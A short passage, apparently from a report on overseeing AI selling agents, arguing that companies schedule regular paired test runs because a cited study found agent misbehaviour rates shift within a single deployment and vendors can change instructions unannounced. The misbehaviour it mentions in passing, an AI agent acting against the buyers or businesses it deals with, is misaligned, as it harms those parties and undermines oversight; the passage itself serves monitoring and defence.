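Waiting for a new version number isn't enough either. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the standing instructions may explain part of this variation, and a vendor can update its selling agent's instructions without telling anyone. The company should therefore set a date for the next paired runs even if it knows of no change, and run them earlier if its daily checks detect one.
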